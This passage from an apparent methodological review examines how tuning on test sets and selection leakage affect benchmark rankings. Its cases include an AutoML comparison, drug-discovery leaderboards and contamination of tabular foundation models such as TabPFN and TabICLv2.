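When every model was tuned on the test set, the winner stayed the same on all five benchmarks. On MNIST-1D, CIFAR-10 and RTE, the order of all eight models stayed the same. On MRPC and CoLA, one pair of adjacent models swapped places on each. These pairs were 0.30 and 0.14 points apart, far less than the variation between runs, so their order was already uncertain.

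Still, the winners on RTE and MRPC lost more than half their lead. The gains were similar but not equal, and on MRPC another tenth of a point would have changed the winner.

#### Why a shared bias largely cancels

Fregonara and colleagues explain the result with two inequalities, which compare the skill and luck terms used earlier. When only B's developer tunes on the test set, B wins if

$$\text{skill}_B + \text{luck}_B^{\text{test}} > \text{skill}_A + \text{luck}_A^{\text{val}}$$

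When both developers tune on the test set, the condition becomes

$$\text{skill}_B + \text{luck}_B^{\text{test}} > \text{skill}_A + \text{luck}_A^{\text{test}}$$

Both luck terms now come from the same rows and from searches of the same size, so they largely cancel. The better method scores higher as long as the difference in skill is larger than the difference in luck.

No theorem guarantees this, so Fregonara and colleagues tested it by experiment. Choosing the best of thirty random configurations also uses little of the information in a test set. When they trained the models on the test examples, every model scored at least 98.9%. For every model, tuning on the test set closed less than a tenth of the gap to that score. The result fits with evidence from new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, on which models scored lower but kept the same order.

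#### Averages and single runs

The stable rankings above are averages over thirty runs, but a typical paper reports results on one split of the data. Fregonara and colleagues therefore also ranked the eight models within each run. The table shows how many of the 28 pairs of models changed order on average.

| Benchmark | New split of the data, all tuned on validation data | Same split, one of the two models tuned on the test set | Same split, both tuned on the test set |
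|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1D | 5.07 | 3.40 | 2.10 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.48 | 1.30 | 1.00 |
| RTE | 5.18 | 4.50 | 2.50 |
| MRPC | 7.21 | 8.63 | 3.60 |
| CoLA | 3.98 | 3.73 | 2.00 |

Within a single run, shared test tuning reorders one to four pairs of models. Drawing a new split without any test tuning reorders at least twice as many, so a reader who accepts a ranking from one split already accepts more reordering than shared test tuning adds. This comparison makes test tuning look slightly better than it should, because the rankings in the last column come from the same trained models and test rows, while those in the first column come from different ones.

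#### Where test tuning is already the custom

These results matter because in some fields most published scores come from data that was also used to tune or select models. Besides the official PyTorch example for ImageNet and the code for BERT, DeiT, BEiT and MAE, described earlier, Fregonara and colleagues list RoBERTa, whose developers kept the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy and reported its score on the same split. They also list the image-model library timm and the code for ConvNeXt, another image model, which both present hyperparameter searches as experiments on the data used for the reported results.

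Fregonara and colleagues suspect that researchers tune on the test set because training has become so expensive, and because they assume that comparing test-tuned models with each other is reasonable. Their experiments support that assumption for models like those they tested. They call the effect "relatively benign" when everyone does it, and they ask researchers to disclose when they tune on the test set.

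### When only some developers do

In the same experiments, Fregonara and colleagues tuned one model at a time on the test set while its rivals kept their validation-tuned scores. Across the 40 combinations of model and benchmark, the model was already in first place in five, and it overtook at least one rival in 18 of the other 35. On MNIST-1D, RTE and MRPC, a model took first place this way. The ranking was most stable on CIFAR-10, with one change, because the gains there were tiny.

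Some research fields have a mix of methods that were tuned on the test set and methods that were not. *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?* (2026) audits 14 recent code bases for graph-level anomaly detection, the task of finding unusual graphs, such as odd molecules, in a collection. Eight of them use test labels to make choices. One, FGS-GLAD, reloads the saved state with the best test score and sets a threshold from errors on the test data. Other code bases, such as HimNet and FANFOLD, score the test data only once, after training. A table that copies published numbers for all of these methods would compare test-tuned scores with scores from methods that had no such advantage.

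Intrusion detection research has a similar problem. According to *Where the Numbers Come From* (2026), the detectors Orthrus and Velox choose checkpoints by their test scores, MAGIC sets its alarm threshold from test results, and ThreaTrace uses test results to decide which models to accept. PIDSMaker, a framework that brings several detectors together, offers one rule that chooses checkpoints by test score for all of them. Detectors compared within that framework share the advantage of selection on test data, but a new detector tuned on validation data lacks it when compared against their scores.

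#### An automated search that peeked

Zhang and Zhao found the problem in their own system, Orcetra, an AutoML program that searches automatically for a good model and settings for a table of data. They compared it with two established AutoML systems, FLAML and AutoGluon, on 513 public datasets with a limit of 60 seconds each. Orcetra had the best score on 57.1% of the datasets, AutoGluon on 21.6% and FLAML on 10.9%, with ties on the rest. A significance test on Orcetra's wins and losses against FLAML gave a p-value of about $10^{-45}$.

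The comparison had two serious faults. Orcetra scored every candidate on the test rows and reported the best score, while its rivals chose theirs using training data and used the test rows once. Orcetra also took too long. It checked the clock only before starting a new candidate, so a slow candidate could run far past the time limit. Its median time per dataset was 120 seconds, compared with 70 for FLAML and 62 for AutoGluon.

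Zhang and Zhao then ran a corrected comparison on 143 of the datasets. Orcetra now chose its model on validation rows held out from the training data, retrained that model on all the training rows and scored it once on the test rows. An external program enforced the time limit, and each system got an equal share of the machine. On 104 datasets they also recorded what Orcetra would have scored under other rules in the same search.

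| Protocol | Datasets | Orcetra wins | AutoGluon wins | FLAML wins | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 143 | 59.4% | 19.6% | 11.2% | 9.8% |
| Corrected | 143 | 34.3% | 27.3% | 28.0% | 10.5% |
| Corrected, but Orcetra chooses on test rows and does not retrain | 104 | 37.5% | 26.0% | 27.9% | 8.7% |
| Corrected, but Orcetra does not retrain | 104 | 32.7% | 27.9% | 31.7% | 7.7% |
| Corrected | 104 | 40.4% | 21.2% | 29.8% | 8.7% |

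After the correction, Orcetra won 73 and lost 62 of its decided comparisons with FLAML, and won 68 and lost 62 against AutoGluon. Neither difference is statistically significant, so the original victory did not hold.

Choosing on the test rows explains only part of the 25-point fall. The third and fourth rows of the table differ only in which data rows Orcetra used to choose, and their win rates differ by 4.8 points, or five of the 104 datasets. Zhang and Zhao attribute most of the remaining 20 points to unequal computing time. The share of wins rose from 11.2% to 28.0% for FLAML, which had been affected most by competition for the machine.

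Their files also contain accidental evidence for this. They re-ran 131 regression datasets (where the task is to predict a number instead of a category) to test a new feature, and Orcetra's wins rose from 70 to 91, even though its own score did not change on 117 of them. The rivals did worse because the machine was busier.

It is uncertain how much each of the two causes contributed. The corrected protocol gives Orcetra 40.4% of wins on the 104 datasets but 34.3% on all 143, so the choice of datasets can shift win rates by several points. Unequal time also doesn't explain well Orcetra's lead in an earlier 30-second comparison with FLAML, where it won on 78.4% of the datasets even though the median times were almost equal (30.0 and 31.3 seconds). Zhang and Zhao corrected only the 60-second comparison, so the cause of the 30-second result remains unclear.

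They also measured how much accuracy Orcetra gained by choosing on the test rows. On two-thirds of the 79 classification datasets with paired measurements, the gain was zero because validation and test rows led to the same model or an equally good one. The average gain was only 0.27 points, but the largest was 3.25. In the original comparison, Orcetra's median lead over its better rival on classification datasets was 0.10 points. A win rate counts a narrow win the same as a large one, so a small average bias can matter if it affects close comparisons.

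The gain also grew as the search got longer, from 0.11 points with the first two candidates to 0.27 with eighty. A system that chooses candidates using test rows will therefore seem to make better use of extra time than it does.

#### A test-tuned entry on drug-discovery leaderboards

When one developer on a public leaderboard tunes on the test set, it affects many competitors. In *An End-User Audit of Reproducibility, Data Leakage, and Overfitting*, Koleiev, Stratiichuk and colleagues (2026) examined the Therapeutics Data Commons' 22 leaderboards for ADMET (a drug's absorption, distribution, metabolism, excretion and toxicity). Anyone can download the test sets, including the answers.

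Koleiev and colleagues, most of whom work at the drug-discovery company Receptor.AI, built two versions of their own model for each leaderboard. Both used the same learning algorithm, based on many small decision trees, and the same two-stage search, which first added groups of molecular features one at a time and then tuned the hyperparameters. One version searched with cross-validation on the training molecules, while the other searched on the test molecules.

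The version tuned without the test set reached the top three on 2 of the 22 leaderboards, while the test-tuned version did so on 10 and took first place on five of them. The table shows some of the leaderboards, including two where tuning on the test set didn't help.

| Property (score) | Honest score | Honest rank | Test-tuned score | Test-tuned rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liver injury (AUC) | 0.860 | 16 | 0.942 | 2 |
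| Breakdown by liver microsomes (rank correlation) | 0.554 | 14 | 0.631 | 1 |
| Mutagenicity (AUC) | 0.842 | 10 | 0.872 | 1 |
| Passage through intestinal cells (mean error, lower is better) | 0.288 | 7 | 0.269 | 2 |
| Solubility in fat (mean error, lower is better) | 0.511 | 5 | 0.511 | 5 |
| Bioavailability (AUC) | 0.674 | 21 | 0.715 | 21 |

How far a gain moves a model up the ranking depends on how close the other entries' scores are. On mutagenicity, a gain of 0.03 in AUC moved the model up nine places. On bioavailability, a larger gain did not change its rank because it was too far behind the other entries.

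The figure for the honest version is a little too high. For each leaderboard, Koleiev and colleagues counted the model's best rank from three stages: before the search, after choosing features and after tuning hyperparameters. Picking the best of three by leaderboard rank is a mild form of test tuning. On one leaderboard, the model's second place came from the middle stage, and tuning the hyperparameters afterwards made its rank much worse. The researchers counted the test-tuned version in the same way, so the comparison is still even-handed.

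Some real entries on these leaderboards were also tuned on test data, by accident. GradientBoost and XGBoost, two models by one developer, used code that split the full dataset again before tuning, so the validation set included test molecules. When Koleiev and colleagues corrected the split and reran the evaluation, GradientBoost fell from first to third on one leaderboard and XGBoost from second to eighth on another.

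They don't conclude that leading models in general reached the top by tuning on the test set. Their test-tuned model reached the top three on 10 leaderboards, but another model, MapLight, did so on 17 while using the same molecular features for every property. A developer who tuned separately to each test set would have had no reason to keep the features fixed. This is reasonable evidence that MapLight is good, though it doesn't rule out that its developers used the test scores to choose the shared features.

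### When a shared bias does not cancel

Fregonara and colleagues gave every model the same search space and the same number of tries, and most of the models differed enough in performance to keep their ranks. Tuning every method on the test set is harmless only under conditions like these, and several studies cover cases where they don't hold.

#### Methods with more settings to tune

Wainer and Cawley (2018), in *Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications*, compared 12 algorithms on 115 datasets using both nested cross-validation and a shortcut they call flat cross-validation. The shortcut tunes and scores each algorithm on the same folds, so the reported score is the best one found during tuning.

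The shortcut worked well for someone who needs one good algorithm for one dataset. Both procedures picked the same algorithm in 71% of cases when choosing among the three strongest, and in 62% when choosing among all twelve. When they disagreed, their picks usually had very similar accuracy on new data. On the 32 datasets with at least 2,000 rows, agreement rose to 80% with three algorithms and 71% with twelve.

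The ranking across all the datasets changed more. The table gives the average rank of the three leading algorithms.

| Algorithm | Average rank, nested | Average rank, flat |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 3.4 | 4.0 |
| Support vector machine with a radial kernel | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| Gradient boosting | 4.0 | 3.0 |

Gradient boosting went from third to first, and random forest went from first to third. Gradient boosting had three hyperparameters, one more than either of the others. Wainer and Cawley suspect that the extra hyperparameter gave it more room to fit the folds by chance. They warn that their favourable result doesn't apply to scientists who want to show that one algorithm is better than another. They are also less confident about comparisons between methods with very different numbers of hyperparameters, such as deep networks and simple classifiers.

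Schneider and colleagues' measurements of overtuning also suggest that tuning every method on the test set helps flexible methods most. Overtuning was far more common with a flexible method than with a simple one, and tuning on the test set hides it.

#### Methods that tune unreliably

Cawley and Talbot tested whether three kernel classifiers are ranked correctly when all of them use the shortcut described earlier, which reuses the median settings from the first five splits of a dataset. The shortcut lets some test rows influence the choice of settings, though it isn't pure test tuning.

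| Who used the shortcut | Kernel ridge regression | Gaussian process | Kernel logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.92 | 2.00 | 2.08 |
| Only kernel ridge regression | 1.23 | 2.38 | 2.38 |
| All three | 1.54 | 2.23 | 2.23 |

Measured by average rank over 13 datasets, kernel ridge regression kept about half of its false advantage when all three classifiers used the shortcut, compared with when only it did. The remaining lead wasn't statistically significant, but on five of the datasets the shortcut helped kernel ridge regression significantly more than it helped the Gaussian process.

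Cawley and Talbot then deliberately made the tuning of kernel ridge regression less reliable by scoring each setting on only a few random splits of the training data. Its rank became clearly worse under the unbiased procedure, but this drop did not show up under the biased shortcut. The shortcut favoured the method whose settings were tuned least reliably, even though it was applied to every method.

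Tuning on the test labels can also change the ranking of methods when users would have no labels to tune on. Test-time adaptation methods, for example, adjust a trained model to new, unlabelled data while it is in use, such as when images become blurry. *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms* (2024) compares tuning on the test labels with tuning rules that need no labels from the new data. With the label-free rules, simple methods such as TENT and methods that tolerate poor settings, such as MEMO, rank better than they do after tuning on the test labels. Tuning on even a hundred labelled examples would usually bring accuracy within one percentage point of tuning on all the test labels, but a ranking based on all the labels doesn't show which methods work without any.

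#### Searches of different sizes

Developers don't all try the same number of configurations. By the formula for the best of $K$ scores, chance inflates the top score among thirty equally good candidates about 2.4 times as much as the top score among three. In the simulation described earlier, this difference alone put one of two identical systems about 2.5 points ahead. A new method often benefits, because its developers may spend months tuning it and only an afternoon tuning each rival.

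Most developers also use the results of earlier tries to decide what to try next, either by hand or with an optimisation program. Fregonara and colleagues used random search, which ignores those results, and they say that adaptive searches could produce larger gains. They also ran a longer random search, with a hundred configurations and 10,000 test examples, and the gain stayed small. But they ran it for only one model, which can't show whether a ranking would hold. Koleiev and colleagues combined feature selection with adaptive tuning, and the AUC for liver injury rose by 0.08. The two studies also used different data and models, so we can't tell how much of that rise came from the search method.

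#### Leads that are too small

Even when models get equal hyperparameter searches, tuning on the test set raises some scores more than others. On RTE, DistilBERT gained 2.81 points and RoBERTa 1.26, a difference of 1.55. DistilBERT was too far behind RoBERTa for this to change their order, but if it had trailed by only one point, tuning both models on the test set would have put it ahead.

The largest difference between models' gains from tuning on the test set was 0.84 points on MNIST-1D, 0.65 on CoLA, 0.59 on MRPC and 0.10 on CIFAR-10. These numbers are a rough guide to how large a lead should be to be trusted in a field where everyone tunes on the test set. On RTE, four of the seven gaps between neighbouring models were smaller than 1.55 points, and those models kept their order only because they happened to have similar gains.

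Fregonara and colleagues tested only classification of images, text and short signals. They note that overfitting may be worse in regression, and they did not include the tree-based methods common on tabular data. The conditions that kept their rankings stable are least likely to hold when many flexible methods are compared on small tables and the leads are narrow.

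## When does a dataset used to develop a pretrained model count as contaminated?

A benchmark dataset is contaminated for a model if the model trained on it, or if developers chose between versions of the model based on their scores on it. The second case is harder to judge, because developers of tabular foundation models need real data to guide their work even when they train only on synthetic tables.

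### How real datasets influence a model trained on synthetic tables

Developers start by writing a program that generates artificial tables. The generator that Qu and colleagues wrote for TabICLv2 draws a random network of causes and effects, passes random numbers through it and reads the columns off its nodes. One column serves as the label. A neural network then sees each table with some labels hidden and learns to predict them from the other rows. For classification, training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to make this average as small as possible:

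$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{D \sim p}\left[-\log q_\theta(y_{\text{test}} \mid x_{\text{test}}, D_{\text{train}})\right]$$

Here $p$ is the generator, $D$ is a table drawn from it, and $q_\theta$ is the probability that the network assigns to the hidden labels. TabICLv2 was trained this way on about 35 million tables.

The formula measures performance on artificial tables only, so developers also score the network on a set $V$ of real datasets. They use these scores to watch progress, compare designs and pick a checkpoint. If they train several designs $a$ and save each one after various numbers of steps $t$, the model they release is in effect

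$$(a^*, t^*) = \arg\max_{a,t} \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{d \in V} s(\theta_{a,t}, d)$$

where $s$ is the score on dataset $d$. The labels in $V$ therefore affect which network users get, although the network never trains on them.

In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) compared nine foundation models with conventional methods for predicting loan defaults and losses, and checked whether the models had trained on any of the 21 datasets used. Seven had trained only on synthetic tables. This rules out direct overlap but, as the researchers note, not indirect exposure through decisions made during development or model selection.

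The table lists the ways a dataset can influence a pretrained model, roughly from strongest to weakest. The order isn't strict, since searching over a hundred architectures can leak more information about the dataset than choosing between three checkpoints.

| Route | What reaches the model | Exclude the dataset for this model? |
|---|---|---|
| Training or fine-tuning on the dataset | Rows and labels, through the weights | Yes |
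| Training on a relative, such as a subsample | Some of the same rows and labels | Yes |
| Choosing a checkpoint or stopping point by its score | Scores, through a choice between saved states | Yes |
| Choosing the architecture or hyperparameters by its score | Scores, through many choices | Yes |
| Tuning default settings across a collection that includes it | Scores, through a few numbers | Yes, if the collection is known |
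| Designing for a kind of table on which earlier models did badly | General knowledge about hard tables | No, unless developers compared versions by their scores on it |

### Training on the dataset itself

In *Real-TabPFN*, Garg, Ali and colleagues (2025) continued training the released TabPFNv2 weights on 71 real tables from OpenML and Kaggle, two public sources of datasets. They ran 20,000 steps with one table per step, so each table came up about 280 times on average. At each step the model received the labels of 60% of the sampled rows and learned to predict those of the other 40%. The weights could therefore adapt to the labels of any row in these tables.

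Baesens and colleagues found one of their loan-default datasets, Vehicle Loan, among the 71. Real-TabPFN's AUC on it was 0.6277, compared with 0.6279 for TabPFNv2, which had not trained on it. This difference is typical of those on the other 13 loan-default datasets, which ranged from −0.0017 to +0.0013. Garg and colleagues had used a very small learning rate and a penalty that kept the weights close to their starting values, which probably limited how much the model could memorise.

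Baesens and colleagues kept Vehicle Loan in their comparison and reported the overlap. Keeping it did little harm to their main conclusions, because Real-TabPFN was far from the top. But they say they can't rule out an effect from a single dataset, and they would have lost little by leaving Vehicle Loan out for this model.

Training overlap can distort scores much more in language models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* recomputed the scores of four models on 20 benchmarks, counting every leaked example as wrong. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base's average score fell from 85.2 to 68.6 points, which moved it from first place to last. This correction is harsh, since the model might have solved some of the leaked examples anyway, but two of the other models lost only about 1.5 points under the same correction.

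### Training on a relative of the dataset

Public datasets often exist in several versions, with different names, fewer rows or fewer columns. TabDPT, a foundation model that trains only on real data, learned from 123 OpenML tables by predicting hidden columns. Baesens and colleagues found reduced copies of two of their datasets among these tables. One had 16,714 of the 150,000 rows of Give Me Some Credit, under a generic name but with the same target column. The other had 13,272 of the 30,000 rows of Taiwan Credit Card. A benchmark that splits the full datasets at random will almost certainly put some of those rows in its test set.

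Again there was no clear advantage. Among 33 methods, TabDPT's average rank was 13.0 on the two datasets it had partly seen and 12.5 on the other twelve. It came fifth on Taiwan Credit Card, where it had seen 44% of the rows, and 21st on Give Me Some Credit, where it had seen 11%. One would expect this order from a leak, but Taiwan Credit Card may simply suit the model, and two datasets are too few to tell. Excluding both datasets would move TabDPT from sixth to seventh place on average AUC.

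Developers can filter out relatives, but only of datasets they know about. Garg and colleagues used five checks:

1. They took only tables with more than 10,000 rows, because all their evaluation datasets were smaller.
2. They compared dataset IDs, names and shapes.
3. They compared column names.
4. They computed hashes (short fingerprints) of rows and columns to find exact duplicates.
5. They read the descriptions to make sure that no training table shared a source with an evaluation dataset.

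These checks covered the 29 datasets on which Real-TabPFN's developers planned to evaluate it. Vehicle Loan wasn't one of them, so it stayed in the training data. TabDPT's developers had likewise removed the datasets in their own evaluation suites from its training data. German Credit was in one of those suites, so it was removed, but the two other credit datasets remained. Developers who say they have removed duplicates therefore need to name the benchmark they checked against.

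Qu and colleagues suspect a similar overlap between TabDPT's training data and the regression datasets in TabArena. TabDPT, with tuning and ensembling, had an average rank of 5.31 on those datasets and did much worse on classification. But Baesens and colleagues saw the same pattern with seven regression datasets that aren't in TabDPT's training list. Its average rank on them was 6.71 out of 27 methods, compared with about 12.6 out of 33 on classification, so regression may simply be a strength of the model. These seven loan datasets don't rule out overlap with TabArena, but a good result alone is weak evidence of a leak. Comparing TabDPT's training list with TabArena's datasets would show whether they overlap.

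### Choosing a checkpoint by the dataset's score

TabPFNv2's developers trained it on synthetic tables but chose the checkpoint by its performance on real datasets. *A Closer Look at TabPFN v2* (Ye, Liu and Chao, 2025) compares the model with 26 other methods on TALENT, a collection of 300 tables. To avoid a biased evaluation, the paper excludes the 27 TALENT datasets that had guided the choice of checkpoint. It also excludes 12 datasets with more than ten classes, which TabPFNv2 can't handle directly, leaving 261.

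The formula for the best of $K$ scores gives an idea of how large the bias might be. Suppose a developer saves 20 equally good checkpoints and picks the one with the best average over $N$ datasets. If the errors are independent and have standard deviation $\sigma$ on each dataset, the winner's average is too high by

$$\frac{\sigma\,\kappa_{20}}{\sqrt{N}}$$

With the 1.26-point error used earlier and 60 datasets, this comes to 0.3 points, compared with 2.4 points for a choice based on one dataset. "Error" has a broader meaning here than it did for rows, because a checkpoint may really be better at one of the 60 tables without being better at tables in general. That advantage doesn't help a user with a different table.

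A bias of 0.3 points would favour the model by almost two standard errors in a ranking on the same 60 datasets, because averaging over them reduces the uncertainty of a benchmark result to 0.16 points. On TALENT, only 27 of the 288 datasets with at most ten classes are affected, so the bias would raise the average by about 0.03 points. Checkpoints from one training run resemble each other, so the true bias should be smaller than these estimates.

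Ye and colleagues probably removed very little bias by excluding development datasets, but they lost less than a tenth of their usable datasets. Exclusion matters much more for a benchmark that consists mostly of development datasets.

Early stopping works the same way, since the developer chooses $t$ by watching the scores. In one experiment, Qu and colleagues trained TabICLv2's network on data from the generator of its predecessor, TabICL, and the loss on real validation data rose during the second half of training. A developer who responded by stopping halfway would have used the labels of the validation datasets, although no gradient came from them.

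### Choosing the architecture and hyperparameters

Qu and colleagues compared variants of TabICLv2 on 60 datasets from a list published by TabPFNv2's developers. They trained each variant for 280,000 steps and scored it on two splits of each dataset, with at most 2,048 training rows. Three changes each added about 100 Elo points, equivalent to a 64% win rate: giving the network the labels at an earlier stage, replacing the AdamW optimiser with Muon, and modifying the attention mechanism in a way that helps the model with longer tables. Two other changes added less.

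A 64% win rate on 60 datasets means about 38 wins, which is only 2.2 standard errors above an even split, so a gain of this size could be luck. Qu and colleagues also list about twenty other ideas they tried, mostly in smaller experiments, and warn that results vary between training runs. Anyone who keeps the ideas that helped from a list that long will probably keep a few that helped only by chance. Still, the whole model also did well on TALENT after they excluded the development datasets, so most of the improvement must be real.

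*TabPFN-2.5* (2025) describes a wider search. Prior Labs, the company behind the recent TabPFN models, trained about 100 models with different settings for the architecture, training procedure and synthetic data, and scored them on its own validation suite. With about 50 hyperparameters and only 100 results, simple interpolation would have overfitted, so the company gave the results to TabPFNv2 as a small table and had it predict the scores of 10,000 other configurations. Prior Labs then did full training runs in the most promising regions of the search space.

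Only about 100 of those scores came from real data, so this wasn't equivalent to 10,000 tries on the validation suite. But the predictions based on those 100 results also reflect any luck in them. Every dataset in the suite is a development dataset for TabPFN-2.5, and readers need the full list to know which public benchmarks are affected.

#### Why TabICLv2's generator had little feedback from real data

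Qu and colleagues developed their generator mostly without experimental feedback, both to avoid overfitting the validation datasets and because testing each detail would have been impractical.

Their training times show how much computation this takes. The first and longest stage of training, with 500,000 steps, took about 20 days on one H100 graphics processor. At that rate, a 280,000-step trial takes about 11 days. The generator has dozens of adjustable parts, including eight types of random function, several ways to combine them, and random distributions for the number of columns, classes and categories.

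Qu and colleagues designed the generator for variety, useful built-in assumptions and fast computation, rather than testing its parts one by one. Real data had some influence, since they had noticed that several columns in a real table often have the same number of categories and made the generator imitate this. They also ran a few experiments on the generator. Adding noise made no difference, but filtering out tables with nothing to learn helped. They report two programming mistakes in the generator, one of which disabled a feature they had intended to use. Such mistakes can be easier to miss when nobody tunes each part by its score.

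The generator as a whole made the largest difference in the TabICLv2 experiments. Switching to the older generator made TabICLv2 perform worse than the original TabICL. The 60 datasets had influenced the generator less than any other component, which makes it harder to attribute TabICLv2's success to selection leakage.

The argument for excluding the 60 datasets anyway is that developers make many small choices, and each one can add a little bias.

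### Default settings tuned across datasets

Conventional methods have no pretraining, but someone chose their default settings. In 2024, Holzmüller, Grinsztajn and Steinwart published defaults for neural networks and boosted trees that they had tuned for average performance on one collection of datasets and tested on another. AutoML systems can similarly use a portfolio, a fixed list of settings that did well on past datasets, and try each setting on a new dataset.

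The formula for choosing a checkpoint also applies to choosing default hyperparameters. If a developer tries 20 defaults for a boosted-tree method and keeps the one with the best average over 60 datasets, the bias on those datasets is the same as when choosing among 20 checkpoints of a neural network. A benchmark that excludes datasets for TabICLv2 because Qu and colleagues used them to choose its architecture should also exclude, for each baseline, the datasets used to tune its defaults.

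One reason to worry less about conventional methods is that benchmarks usually tune them again for each dataset. Ye and colleagues gave each conventional method 100 tuning tries per dataset and TabPFNv2 none, so the conventional methods' defaults mattered little. Defaults matter more when a benchmark ranks methods without tuning. Qu and colleagues did this in an experiment with only 16 labelled rows per table, where they included XGBoost and CatBoost with pre-tuned defaults.

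The second, practical reason is that nobody can list every dataset that influenced the defaults of a library with a long history. Researchers have compared methods on public credit data for more than twenty years. But this unfairly discourages disclosure, because developers who publish a list of their development datasets can't use those datasets in comparisons, while developers who kept no records can still use any dataset. Benchmark maintainers can reduce the problem by asking for the list with each new set of tuned defaults and marking older methods as having an unknown history.

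Some defaults leave no room for a lucky choice. TabICLv2 averages its predictions over several shuffled copies of a table, and Qu and colleagues tested different numbers of copies on TALENT itself. Accuracy was 0.20% higher with eight copies than with one, and 0.26% higher with 32. More copies never made the results worse, so there was no lucky number to pick. The team used eight on TabArena to match a competitor's setting.

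### Designing for published weaknesses

In June 2026, Purucker and colleagues released BeyondArena, a benchmark that includes harder kinds of tables than TabArena does. In some, the test rows come from a later period than the training rows, or from a different group, such as another hospital. Foundation models did worse than tuned conventional methods on these tables, and on tables with very many rows or columns, with text, or with columns that have many categories.

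Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) presents a model built with these weaknesses in mind. The company adjusted its generator to produce more realistic tables with many columns, with categorical columns that take many values, and with test rows from a different group than the training rows. It also changed how the network represents individual cells, partly to handle those categorical columns better. TabPFN-3.5 came first overall on BeyondArena and beat its predecessor in every category of the benchmark.

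This is selection leakage only if someone compared versions of the generator by their scores on BeyondArena. Prior Labs' description of the kinds of table it aimed for doesn't show that it used the scores to choose between versions. A developer who knows that foundation models struggle with wide tables can generate more of them without looking at the benchmark's labels again.

The argument for caution is that aiming at a benchmark's categories can still favour that benchmark. If BeyondArena's wide tables are unusual, a generator that imitates them may help there and nowhere else. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* makes a similar distinction for language models, using "benchmaxxing" to mean optimising towards a benchmark without training on its test examples. The suggested sign is a high score that doesn't carry over to new or slightly changed tasks. For example, Kimi-K3.1-Pro's success rate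 on 89 programming tasks fell from 83.8% to 68.0% after other researchers changed the requirements or the starting code. The changed tasks may have been harder, so the drop alone doesn't prove overfitting.

The same test for TabPFN-3.5 would use new tables of the kinds it targets. The existing results suggest a general improvement, because the model also came first on TALENT, which was not designed around these weaknesses. Neural networks with per-dataset tuning and ensembling still did better on grouped data, one of Prior Labs' targets, in the full BeyondArena. On some grouped datasets, Prior Labs also gave its model the group identifier, which departs slightly from the official procedure and could account for part of the improvement on those datasets.

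Model developers can hardly avoid knowing what benchmarks contain. Purucker, Erickson and Hutter co-wrote both BeyondArena and the report on TabPFN-3, the model before TabPFN-3.5, and Holzmüller and Varoquaux worked on both BeyondArena and TabICLv2. If knowing a benchmark's content were enough to contaminate it, few experts could build both models and benchmarks. A better criterion is whether anyone used the benchmark's scores to choose between versions of a model, because developers can record and report that.

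### Contamination depends on the model

Whether a benchmark dataset is contaminated depends on the model being evaluated. The 60 validation datasets are contaminated for TabPFNv2 and TabICLv2, but they are still ordinary test data for a random forest whose settings nobody tuned on them.

The simplest fair rule for comparing several models is to leave out every dataset that is contaminated for any of them. If a benchmark dropped those datasets only for the affected model, that model's average rank would cover different datasets from the others'. But the rule can exclude more datasets with each added model. If two teams each develop on 60 datasets, a comparison of their models loses up to 120.

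Qu and colleagues kept that number at 60 by reusing TabPFNv2's list. Some of the bias may also cancel when they compare the two models with each other, as it does when all developers tune on the same test set, but the bias in favour of both models over a random forest remains. Reuse also means that developers make new choices on the same tables with each generation of models, often starting from ideas that had already done well on those tables, so a good score there becomes a less reliable sign that a change will help on new data.

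### What successor models inherit

Real-TabPFN started from the TabPFNv2 checkpoint, and Garg and colleagues deliberately kept its weights close to that checkpoint. The datasets used to choose the checkpoint therefore also count as contaminated for Real-TabPFN, even if they are not among its 71 training tables.

Prior Labs made RealTabPFN-2.5 by training TabPFN-2.5 further on 43 real tables, and removed any overlap between those tables and TabArena or its own internal benchmarks. Qu and colleagues also evaluated the model on TALENT, where it had a better average rank than plain TabPFN-2.5 (5.11 compared with 5.45). They attribute this to training on real data. But unless Prior Labs' internal benchmarks cover TALENT, some of the 43 tables could also be in it, and part of the gain would then come from overlap. This wouldn't explain TabICLv2's lead over RealTabPFN-2.5 on TALENT, because overlap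 would have helped RealTabPFN-2.5.

Tabular models also reuse ideas from one another. TabICLv2's generator adapts three of its eight function types from TabPFNv2. According to Baesens and colleagues, TabPFN-3 adopted TabICL's method of compressing each row before comparing rows, and Prior Labs says that the generator for TabPFN-3.5 drew on TabICLv2's. If reusing an idea were enough to contaminate a model, almost every recent tabular model would be contaminated by its rivals' development data.

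A workable rule is that a successor model inherits contamination when it copies weights or tuned numbers, but not when it borrows a published idea. The copied numbers are the result of a search on specific datasets. A borrowed idea has to work again in a new model, and if it only looked good by chance on the first team's datasets, the second team will often find that it doesn't help. That check is weaker when both teams use the same validation datasets, as happened with TabPFNv2 and TabICLv2.

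## How do rankings change when development datasets are excluded?

Suppose method A beats method B on six of ten datasets, and A's developers used three of the ten while designing it. If A won all three, excluding them leaves A ahead on three datasets and B ahead on four. This reversal alone does not show that A owed its lead to selection leakage, because removing any three datasets that A won would have the same effect, whether or not anyone had developed a model on them. Of the 120 ways to remove three datasets from the ten, the 20 that remove only A's wins put B ahead.

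| Wins of A among the three removed datasets | Ways to choose them | Share of all removals | Record of A against B afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 3% | 6 to 1 |
| 1 | 36 | 30% | 5 to 2 |
| 2 | 60 | 50% | 4 to 3 |
| 3 | 20 | 17% | 3 to 4 |

Removing the same number of datasets at random puts B ahead one time in six, so the reversal is weak evidence of leakage. The same proportions would be much stronger evidence with more datasets. If A won 60 of 100 datasets, including all 30 development datasets, removing 30 at random would put B ahead less than one time in a thousand.

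For a fair check, the randomly removed datasets should also have a similar mix of sizes and task types to the development datasets. Developers of a model for small tables tend to develop it on small tables, where it does best, so excluding those tables can lower its rank even without leakage. Excluding small tables can also help a model. On the 300 tables in TALENT, TabICLv2 and RealTabPFN-2.5 do about equally well on datasets with fewer than 10,000 rows, and TabICLv2 is clearly ahead on larger ones, so dropping small datasets would tend to raise TabICLv2's overall win rate.

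### When an exclusion can change the winner

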